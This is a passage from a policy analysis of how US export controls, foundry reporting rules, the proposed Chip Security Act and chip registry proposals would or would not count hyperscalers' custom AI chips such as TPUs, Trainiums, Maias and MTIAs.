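A separate figure for TPU sales would let analysts see roughly how many chips Google had kept, by subtracting the chips sold from their estimates of total production. This would not work for Trainium, because suppliers' revenue gives no usable total for it. Even with a precise sales figure from late 2027 onward, analysts would not know how many Trainium chips Amazon keeps for itself and its cloud customers unless Amazon updates its 1.4 million figure.

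## US export licences and chips a company ships to itself

US export controls on AI chips depend on a chip's speed and destination and, since November 2026, on who will use it remotely. They apply whether or not anyone sells the chip, so Google can need a licence to send a TPU to its own data center abroad. Licences could give BIS exact figures on custom chips but rarely do, because most of these chips probably go to data centers in the United States and so need no export licence.

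### Which chips the rules cover

Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that BIS controls. A note to the entry lists the types of chip it includes, among them graphics processing units, tensor processing units and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). A custom chip therefore gets no exemption for being custom. It only has to be fast enough, and BIS measures that by total processing performance:

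TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip companies usually do. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated at any of them.

A chip falls into the upper tier of the entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added the density test in October 2023 to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some slower or less dense data center chips.

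Trainium2 performs about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,300 × 8 = 10,400, more than twice the main threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,980 | 15,800 | Upper tier |
| Trainium2 | 1,300 | 10,400 | Upper tier |
| Trainium3 | 2,510 | 20,100 | Upper tier |
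| TPU v7 | 4,610 | 36,900 | Upper tier |
| Maia 200 | Over 5,000 | Over 40,000 | Upper tier |
| MTIA 300 | 1,200 | 9,600 | Upper tier |
| MTIA 200 | 354 | 2,830 | Upper tier, because of its density |
| MTIA 100 | 102 | 820 | Not covered |

The only close case is MTIA 200. Its TPP is well below 4,800, but Meta gives its area as 421 square millimetres, so its density is 2,830 ÷ 421 ≈ 6.7, which puts it in the upper tier. With the same TPP and an area above about 478 square millimetres, it would have been in the lower tier. MTIA 100 is too slow for either tier. Meta has not said how many of its hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips are of each model, so outsiders can't tell how many the export rules cover.

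For most of these chips, dividing TPP by 15,800 gives the H100e figure, but the two measures can differ for older chips. Google's TPU v4 performs about 275 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,400, whereas counting only its 8-bit speed would give 2,200. Google puts the v4's area at under 600 square millimetres, so its density is at least 7.3, and it belongs in the upper tier too.

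US law reaches these chips at TSMC's plants in Taiwan because TSMC relies on American technology, software and tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explains in its foundry rule that its controls have applied since October 2022 to advanced chips that are the "direct product" of certain American technology, or that come from a plant which is itself such a product. BIS kept the worldwide reach of this provision in the rule it issued in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

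### From Taiwan to the company's own data center

The export rules apply to shipments out of the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. When Amazon brings a Trainium chip from Taiwan to Indiana, it does none of these, so it needs no export licence. It files only a customs entry, and files nothing if it later moves the chip to Mississippi.

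Amazon can also send a Trainium to its own data center in Ireland without a licence, unless it knows that the site will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If the chip leaves from the United States, Amazon normally has to file an electronic export record, which gives officials the shipment's value and quantity. If the chip goes straight from Taiwan to Ireland, the US government may receive no information about the shipment.

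Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than most countries to be stops on the way to China (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly and began on December 1, according to Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

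These reports are the closest BIS has come to regular records of chips that hyperscalers ship to themselves. The exemption covers both a Trainium that Amazon sends to its own data center in Singapore and an Nvidia GPU that Microsoft buys for Malaysia. If the reports give quantities by model, BIS will be able to keep a running total for each company in each country.

That total would still leave out chips that arrived before the rule took effect and chips in every other country. Amazon has cloud regions in all five countries but has not published a Trainium count for any of them, so outsiders can't estimate what share of its chips the reports will cover. US law generally keeps export filings confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the figures unless BIS decides to release totals.

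For a longer list of countries, exporters need a licence even when the recipient is American. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the US uses to list countries over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. These groups include China and the United Arab Emirates.

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 GPUs, about 19,000 H100e, for its data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Licensing would have given BIS the same kind of information about a shipment of Microsoft's own Maia chips. The public learned the number because Microsoft chose to publish it.

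BIS presumes it will deny a licence application for China, except for some chips below a performance limit it set in January 2026. The same presumption applies to a data center in another country if its owner has a Chinese parent company. Neither case is likely to involve an American company's own TPUs or Maias, so these applications add almost nothing to a count of custom chips.

### Renting the chips from abroad

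A foreign customer can use an American company's chips without having them shipped to it. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

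The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data center. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into an overseas data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Expressed in chips, that is:

- about 760 Nvidia H100s
- about 1,150 Trainium2s
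- about 325 TPU v7s
- at most 300 Maia 200s

The threshold is low for a hyperscaler. A company with 1.4 million Trainium2s would cross it by renting fewer than one in a thousand of them to Chinese customers at a single overseas site. Splitting the chips between several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as one system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use.

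The rule applies if a data center starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, even if the chips never move again. The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then has to get a licence. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one if they want to continue. A hyperscaler that designs, ships and owns a chip can therefore need a licence because of a customer who rents its computing power.

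This gives BIS a reason to look at custom chips abroad, but only in data centers with large Chinese customers. A company that keeps its rentals to Chinese customers under 12 million TPP files nothing under this part of the rule, however many chips it has abroad. The rule also requires exporters and data centers to check who owns and controls their customers. Those checks should produce better records of users, but the records will mostly stay with the companies.

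This licence requirement does not cover chips in the United States. BIS's summary limits the new restrictions to shipments to overseas data centers, so a Chinese company renting TPUs in Ohio does not trigger the requirement. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export control statute so that BIS could control remote access itself, and could therefore require a licence for the TPUs in Ohio as well. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS wrote its own rule in November. Even if Congress enacts it, the licences would concern particular foreign customers, so a cloud company would have to disclose what it rented to them but not the chips it used for its own models.

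### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS came closest to requiring a full count in January 2025, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have extended the licence requirement for the fastest chips to the whole world, with exceptions for shipments that BIS thought posed little risk. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. More than 120 other countries each had a default limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

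Large cloud companies could avoid those country limits by becoming "universal validated end users", a status open to companies that met security standards and came from the United States or an allied country. They could then build data centers in the middle group without a licence for each shipment. BIS required them to keep no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7% in any single country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

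The rule in effect required any cloud company that wanted the status to count all its covered chips and break the total down by country, since the company couldn't otherwise show that it had kept within 7% of its total. The count would have included custom chips, because 3A090 covers them on the same terms as Nvidia's GPUs.

Companies would also have had a reason to include their custom chips, because a higher total raised the limit on what they could place in each middle-group country. Had the rule been in force at the end of 2025, Google's 5 million H100e would have let it place up to 350,000 in one such country. Counting only the GPUs and other chips it had bought, about 1 million H100e, would have cut the limit to 70,000. Because the rule rewarded high totals, while most disclosure rules encourage companies to report as little as possible, BIS would have had to guard against exaggeration,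 for instance by comparing the figures with foundry and customs records.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule, which removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country limits and the validated end user program for data centers.

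Gayed welcomes the repeal as a major deregulation that favors American cloud companies, which is a fair description of its effect on the country limits. The repeal also removed the only one of these export rules that would have required a hyperscaler to total its computing power at home and abroad. The monthly reports for five countries are a much smaller substitute. They record shipments to places where BIS worries about diversion, and they don't require a worldwide total.

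### The January 2026 rule for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to export some AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The agency had Nvidia's H200 in mind, and names it along with AMD's MI325X.

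An applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. The total TPP exported to China can't exceed half of the total shipped to those customers. If Nvidia had shipped them a million H200s, it could send up to 500,000 to China. For a merchant chip, the application gives BIS an exact US sales total for one model, which outsiders can only estimate.

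Amazon's chips would fall within the performance limits. Trainium2 has a TPP of 10,400, and Trainium3 has a TPP of about 20,100, which is just under the maximum. Their memory speeds, about 2,900 and 4,900 gigabytes per second, are also low enough. Google's TPU v6e, with a TPP of about 14,700, would fall within the limits too, but Google's TPU v7 and Microsoft's Maia 200 are too fast.

Trainiums and TPUs may not meet the policy's sales conditions. BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips that were "commercially available in the United States" when the rule was published on January 15, 2026. At that time Amazon only rented out its Trainiums, and Google had not yet reported delivering TPUs to customers' data centers. Someone could still argue that a chip anyone can rent is commercially available, since BIS doesn't define the phrase and the binding text of the rule doesn't repeat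 it.

The limit on exports to China, which is half the number of chips a company has shipped to commercial customers, is harder to get around. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2s by February 2026 but kept them all, so on the natural reading of the rule it had shipped none to commercial customers and couldn't export any. If BIS instead treated rented chips as shipped, Amazon could export up to 700,000, and its application would contain an official count of the Trainium2s it rents out.

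Either way, BIS learns the number only if Amazon applies to sell the chip in China, and Amazon has announced no plan to do so. Microsoft and Meta have no more reason to apply than Amazon does. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year, and all of them will be for products that a company wants to sell in China.

The policy is also limited to exports from the United States. The chips have to pass through the country so that an independent American laboratory can test a sample of each batch to confirm their specifications. The laboratory has no reason to count the exporter's other chips. The January rule is therefore nearly useless for counting custom chips, although it requires the kind of figure that analysts of the TPU and Trainium lack.

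### The Chip Security Act

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips abroad, so that officials could check where the chips are and whether someone had diverted them.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill's requirement would apply to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country", starting no later than a year after the bill became law. The text does not mention a sale, so a TPU that Google ships to its own data center in Finland would be covered as much as a GPU that Nvidia sells to a Finnish company, provided the bill's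 definition of a covered chip includes both. The bill as introduced defined covered chips by their control list entries, including 3A090.

The Commerce Department could choose among several ways of checking:

- Inspectors or auditors could visit the site and take an inventory of the chips.
- Companies could attest to where their chips are.
- The chip could reply to a signal from a server at a known place. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two.

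The choice of method would matter a great deal for counting chips. Regular inventories, which produce a number for each site, would give the government its first count of custom chips abroad. Signals could also produce a count if every chip had to respond and the government kept the results. How much the government learned from company statements would depend on what the Department required them to include.

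Checks on custom chips would also be less independent than checks on merchant chips. Nvidia would provide the mechanism for checking its customers' GPUs, whereas Google would provide the mechanism for checking its own TPUs, unless the Department put someone else in charge. Google is unlikely to secretly send its own TPUs to China, so this weakness matters less for stopping smuggling than it would for measuring how much computing power Google has.

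The bill would not cover chips in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 22% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 went to other countries, some of it in chips that China makes itself and US law mostly doesn't cover. If custom chips are distributed in about the same way, even perfect location checks would cover less than a quarter of new ones. The share for custom chips may be lower, since the known Trainium2 campuses and most of Anthropic's planned TPU capacity are in the United States.

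Rehman's main objections are about enforcement. Inspections would be "periodic", which could give a site time to hide that chips are missing, and the deadlines are long. The objection to periodic inspections is reasonable for smuggled GPUs but matters less for a hyperscaler's own building, where a hundred thousand chips are hard to move before an inspector arrives.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm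 the account. Nobody seems to have publicly asked Google or Amazon whether they could track the TPU or Trainium.

Congress had not decided by early December 2026 whether to pass the Chip Security Act. Its supporters were trying to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 13 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America. On November 18 Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December. The Chip Security Act could become law within weeks, in a form that differs from the committee's version,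 or be left out of the defense bill.

### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed export controls to keep advanced computing power away from China and other rivals, so it would be unfair to fault them for not counting chips in Ohio. The agency's foundry rule traces the controls back to 2022 and cites the military uses of AI as the reason for them. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, praised the rule for the same reason in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's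 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, evaluates location checks as a way to enforce export controls.

For stopping smuggling, a chip that stays with its designer is a low priority, because it never reaches the intermediaries that smugglers appear to use. BIS has limited staff, and an official who spent time on Google's TPUs in Iowa would have less time for GPUs disappearing in Southeast Asia. This argument is persuasive, and it means that a small number of licence files for custom chips doesn't show that the controls are failing.

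It is less persuasive as a reason for the government to do without domestic figures, because export policy has started to depend on them. Under the January 2026 rule, how much an exporter may send to China depends on how much it has shipped in the United States. BIS says it wants to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. BIS can enforce the rule's 50% limit with sales figures for a single product, but to compare the two countries it needs an estimate of all American computing power. An estimate based on sales would miss most TPUs, Trainiums, Maias and MTIAs and make the American lead look smaller than it is.

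Outside sales also weaken the case for giving custom chips low priority, because buyers can resell them. BIS can apply its existing rules to a resold TPU. But if TPUs turned up in China, investigators would want to know how many Google had sold and to whom, and they would have no licence files for sales to American buyers.

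## The US foundry report and the designers it leaves out

TSMC's order book covers nearly all custom chips, including the many that never need an export licence. Since 2025, BIS has required foundries to report the designer, model and quantity of some AI chips every quarter. Counting TPUs, Trainiums, Maias and MTIAs would require much the same figures, but the designers of those chips are exempt.

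### Why BIS wrote the foundry rule

Foundries often had to rely on their customers to tell them how fast a chip was, and therefore whether export controls covered it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had seen Chinese companies and others repeatedly use intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls, and concluded that such buyers might understate a chip's speed when ordering it. In January 2025 it issued a rule to address false claims by customers.

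BIS had already told foundries in 2023 to investigate any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches a chip calculates with. But some chips with fewer transistors are fast enough to need a licence. A customer could also order silicon just under the limit and hire another company to package it into a product that exceeds the performance thresholds. The foundry can't always find this out by examining the design, because its contract may forbid that and a chip's speed is hard to work out from a design file.

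BIS therefore based the new rule on the production process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can verify. On the same day it added 16 companies in China and Singapore to the Entity List, which names organizations subject to special licence requirements. They included the AI company Sophgo, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025).

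### The presumption and how a foundry rebuts it

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any advanced logic chip it wants to export is a data center chip in the upper tier of 3A090. A logic chip processes data instead of storing it. It counts as advanced if the foundry uses a 16- or 14-nanometer or newer process, or non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors.

That definition takes in ordinary processors for phones and cars. Normally a chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers falls outside the upper tier if its total processing performance is below 4,800, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures* points out. The presumption suspends that exclusion until the foundry rebuts it, which it can do in any of these ways:

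- An approved or authorized designer gives the foundry the chip's performance figures, showing that it falls outside the upper tier.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a separate BIS list confirms the same. The first version of that list had 24 names.

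For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A foundry can estimate the number from the size of the silicon:

transistors ≈ transistors per square millimeter × area in square millimeters

A chip made on a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimeters. If a package contains several pieces of advanced silicon, the foundry adds up their transistors, so a customer can't stay under the limit by splitting one large processor into two.

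Approved designers are companies that BIS and other agencies have vetted and put on a published list. Authorized designers aren't on the list, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country BIS specifies. They can't be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent company there. They must also agree to give the foundry the information it needs for a quarterly report to BIS.

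Chinese designers can't be approved or authorized, so they depend on the transistor count. Morales reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (November 2026) that the controls threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars. The article calls the controls new, but the 2025 rule already banned relying on the customer's own specifications.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected mainly to how many harmless chips the presumption catches. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a foundry's own test chips, and the shared wafers on which several customers make prototypes. It also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors, which do no calculation and only help the foundry make an even surface, out of the count. None of its seven comments on the foundry provisions opposed the quarterly report.

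The presumption is correct for a TPU v7 or a Trainium2, so TSMC has nothing to rebut. These chips would affect BIS's records only if the quarterly report included them.

### What a foundry reports

The report comes under section 743.9 of the export regulations. BIS requires a foundry that makes upper-tier chips for an authorized designer to provide:

- the company that designed each chip
- the product name, and the model number if the foundry knows it
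- the number of chips it sold to the customer during the quarter

The foundry also gives the customer's name, address and contact person, and answers 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. Examples include whether the company lacks a website, whether it is paying more than the market price, and whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it proceeds.

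The reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, and each report is due within 30 days. The first was due by May 31, 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many design them.

The quantity and model number are the most valuable items in a foundry report for counting chips. They would give the number of chips of each model directly, without anyone having to guess a price, a profit margin or a customer's share.

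How well the system works in practice is uncertain. The questionnaire was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*. But that month a member of the House of Representatives urged the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

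### Who is exempt

BIS put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and their design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. TSMC therefore doesn't have to report how many TPUs it sells to Broadcom.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel are also on the list, so the exemption is not specific to custom chips. As a result, BIS receives no quarterly foundry figures for the companies that order most of the world's advanced AI chips. The exemption matters less for Nvidia because it publishes its revenue and has disclosed some shipment totals.

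BIS wrote in the preamble, which explains the rule, that foundries must keep checking both authorized and approved designers and report the results. This seems to contradict the exemption, but the preamble isn't binding, and the text BIS added to the regulations is. Under section 743.9, a foundry reports on chips it makes for authorized designers but may leave out deliveries to a company that is both authorized and approved. If Alphabet is only approved, the section doesn't apply to it, and if Alphabet is both, the exemption applies.

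Under another provision, a company leaving the approved list must keep reporting until BIS has removed it. But the reporting paragraph that provision refers to covers only authorized designers, so the provision doesn't create a reporting duty for others.

The rest of the preamble supports the same reading. BIS wrote that the reports were meant to show it companies missing from the initial list, and that it could impose reporting on approved designers later, which it wouldn't need to do if they were already covered. Mondaq's legal summary, *BIS issues export control compliance requirements for semiconductor fabricators*, also ties the reports to authorized designers. The contradictory sentence is probably a drafting mistake. The preamble has at least one other mismatch with the binding text. It starts the first reporting period on January 31, 2025, while the binding text starts it on January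 15.

The exemption might not fully cover Trainium. Amazon is on the list of approved companies, but its subsidiary Annapurna Labs does much of the chip's design work. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to state that wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies are approved too, which suggests that its members weren't sure.

The other uncertainty concerns Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that helps Amazon with Trainium and isn't on the list. If Alchip is an authorized designer and orders some of the chips from TSMC, TSMC may have to report them. If Amazon counts as the designer of those chips, TSMC could argue that it makes them for an approved company. BIS added five definitions with the rule, but none covers which firm is the designer when two share the work. BIS may therefore have a partial, unpublished count of Trainiums.

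### BIS's reasons

BIS exempted the approved designers because it considers them unlikely to misdescribe a chip or pass it to a banned buyer. An interagency committee reviewed each company's export record, ownership, headquarters, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. If the aim is to catch shell companies, the exemption makes sense, because Google has no need to hide a TPU order from TSMC and a questionnaire asking whether Microsoft has a website would serve no purpose.

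The paperwork burden, which BIS also wanted to keep light, is a weak reason for leaving out the quantities. BIS estimated that the rule's reporting and related requests would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours, or about 14 minutes per submission. Adding the four hyperscalers, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek would mean 28 company reports a year, which would take less than seven hours at that rate. Even if BIS's estimate is a hundred times too low, the work would take under 700 hours a year for an industry that sells chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

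Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle. A quarterly list of quantities by chip model would reveal the size and timing of each company's AI plans, and the companies would worry about leaks even if BIS never published it.

BIS could demand reports from approved designers that "present U.S. national security or foreign policy concerns". It could also suspend or revoke a company's approval. BIS describes the reporting power as a response to a problem with a particular company. Using it to count all the hyperscalers' chips would serve a different purpose, and BIS would do better to amend section 743.9 openly. It can change export rules without first asking for public comment, as it did with the foundry rule.

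### The deadline of December 31, 2026

BIS designed the authorized status as a stopgap. Under the original rule, from April 13, 2026, a company could hold the status only after applying to become an approved designer, and only for 180 days from its application. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April 13 date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. The extension changed nothing else in the rule, so it did not address the industry's requests.

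BIS's online copy of the list still had the original 33 names in December 2025, almost a year after the rule took effect. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. Any designers it has added since December 2025 are also exempt.

Once the deadline passes, the quarterly reports will cover fewer companies. An applicant drops out of them when BIS approves it, or after 180 days of waiting, when it loses its authorized status. Either way, it would appear in only two or three reports after applying. The April notice also says that BIS must receive applications by December 31. If BIS enforces that, the last companies will lose their authorized status by June 29, 2027, leaving none to report on. The binding text has no such cutoff, so new designers could still apply later and appear in the reports for a few months each.

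BIS could extend the deadline again. If it doesn't, the only foundry records of this kind will shrink to cover just a few newcomers in the same year that Microsoft and Meta plan to install their new chips in large numbers.

### If TSMC had to report the hyperscalers' chips

To cover the four hyperscalers' chips from the start, BIS would have had to apply section 743.9 to their design partners too. TSMC sells Google's TPUs to Broadcom, so an exemption for Broadcom would have kept the TPUs out of the reports even if Google had lost its own exemption.

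Epoch AI's mistaken estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025 shows how much the reports could have added. By the end of November 2025, BIS would have had reports covering sales through October 31. If sales followed Epoch AI's later timeline, the reports would have shown about 880,000 Trainium2s, on top of roughly 300,000 from 2024. To reach 2.5 million, Amazon would have needed another 1.3 million in two months, more than it had received since the launch. TSMC sells chips somewhat before Amazon receives them, so the reported number would have been a little higher, but BIS would still have known that 2.5 million was implausible.

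The reports would help most when Google changes TPU generations, which is when outside estimates are least certain. With a quantity for each model, BIS wouldn't need to estimate. It would also have its first count of Maia chips and could see how many of Meta's chips are MTIA 200s or later models, which 3A090 covers.

BIS would first need to define what counts as one chip. A foundry may sell bare pieces of silicon, and some packages contain more than one, so counting pieces instead of packages could double the total, as it did on Nvidia's Blackwell slide.

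BIS would also need to clarify which sales belong in the report. A foundry lists the chips it sold during the quarter, but the regulations describe the report as covering exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, which arguably leaves out chips delivered to the United States. Under that reading, TSMC could omit most custom chips even if BIS ended the exemption. BIS could require foundries to report all sales, but its authority to do so is less certain, since the export control law is chiefly about those three kinds of movement. The law also lets BIS take other steps needed to carry it out, and BIS could argue that requiring all sales to be reported is one of them.

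Even a complete report would answer only some of the questions about a custom chip:

| Question | Would a foundry report answer it? | What else BIS would need |
|---|---|---|
| How many of each model did TSMC sell? | Yes | A clear definition of one chip |
| Which of Broadcom's chips are TPUs? | Yes, because TSMC names the designer of each chip | Nothing, if the product names are clear |
| How many did TSMC sell before 2025? | No | Older records from TSMC |
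| Who owns the chips now? | No | Sales and lease contracts |
| Where are they? | No | Shipping records, and later moves |
| Are they running, and for whom? | No | The data center operator's records |

The foundry report's failure to show who ends up owning the chips would have mattered little while Google kept nearly all its TPUs, but it matters more now that TPUs are also sold and leased to other companies. TSMC would report selling a Google-designed chip to Broadcom, and BIS couldn't tell from that whether the chip went to Google, Anthropic or a leasing company. The report also wouldn't show Google's sales to Meta and Oracle, which happen after the foundry's part is over.

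BIS could narrow down where the chips are by subtracting the exports it knows about from TSMC's sales. If TSMC had sold a million chips of one model and BIS had records of 100,000 going to data centers abroad, at most 900,000 would be in the United States. The true number could be lower, because BIS may not hear of every shipment between foreign countries.

If the reports also had to cover Nvidia and AMD, BIS could multiply the quantity of each model by its total processing performance and add up the results for nearly all the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes, both custom and merchant. Subtracting known exports from that total would give an upper limit on the processing performance that American data centers had received since the reports began.

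## Chip registries and reports on large computing clusters

If TSMC had to report the hyperscalers' orders, BIS would learn how many TPUs and Trainiums TSMC had sold, but not where they went next. A chip registry, an official record of individual chips, their owners and usually their locations, would track the chips after that sale. The United States has no such registry for AI chips, but researchers have proposed several since 2023.

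Whether a registry would include custom chips depends mostly on what triggers a listing, which could be an export, a sale, manufacture or a declaration by the owner. In 2023 the US government also tried a simpler approach, requiring reports on large computing clusters, which are groups of chips that a fast network links into one system. This requirement applied no matter who had designed the chips.

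Two chips in Ohio make the designs easier to compare: an Nvidia B300 that Microsoft buys through a server manufacturer, and a TPU v7 that Google orders through Broadcom and keeps.

### Registries of exports and sales

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, designed its registry to catch smugglers. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommends that BIS collect data on exported AI chips through licences that it would approve by default. Owners would then report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

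Neither of the Ohio chips would be on that list, because they stay in the United States after arriving from Taiwan. If they went to Finland, both could be on it, since an export licence doesn't depend on a sale. An export registry therefore covers merchant and custom chips on the same terms, but it omits those in the United States, which has most of both kinds.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, propose a simpler version that BIS could adopt under its existing powers. A company would notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within three months, if the change involved "a foreign location or entity". The previous owner would list each item's serial number, product name, new owner and new site by the end of the following month.

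The draft rule counts "transfers between different buildings of the same company" as a change of location. Google would therefore have to report moving a few hundred TPU servers between two of its Finnish sites, even without a sale. Such reports would improve on sales data for custom chips abroad.

The draft does not make clear whether it covers the TPU in Ohio. Read literally, it does, because the chip's move from Taiwan is a change of location involving a foreign place. BIS would then receive a record of nearly every custom chip entering the United States. But other clauses refer only to "exports", and Grunewald and Fist present the rule as a way to track chips outside the United States. BIS would probably read it that way too, unless it rewrote the text to cover imports. The draft also does not count a lease as a change of ownership, so the records would not link Anthropic to the TPUs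 it leases.

A registry that started with chip sellers would include Nvidia's B300 but miss chips that companies design and keep, such as the TPUs Google uses itself. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* argues that the government could run a registry by working with only two or three companies, including Nvidia and AMD, because most other designers were "selling cloud access to their custom, in-house chips". That makes the registry cheap to run, but at the end of 2025 Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2s together had the computing power of about 4.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google now sells some TPUs, so the registry would cover those.

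The gap narrows if design partners also have to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that "producers, sellers and resellers" report transfers to a registry that the United States and its allies would set up. Under that wording, Broadcom would report delivering the TPU to Google, much as Nvidia would report selling the B300. The registry would then list Google as the owner, but it would show which data center had the chip only if Google also had to report moves between its own sites.

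### Registries that begin at the factory

Chips can be counted where they are made, whether or not they are later sold. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes doing this to help verify that companies and countries obey rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for evidence of forbidden training, so they would need a complete list to sample from. Shavit lists Google's TPUs among the chips to cover, along with Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

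The list would grow in stages:

- Monitors count the advanced chips at each plant. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below.
- The makers move wafers, and later the separate pieces of silicon, by secure transport. If any go missing, the last company to hold them is responsible.
- When a finished chip reaches its final owner, a "chip owner directory" links the chip's unique number to that owner.
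- The owner reports when it resells the chip or the chip is damaged, and inspectors confirm the entries during their random checks.

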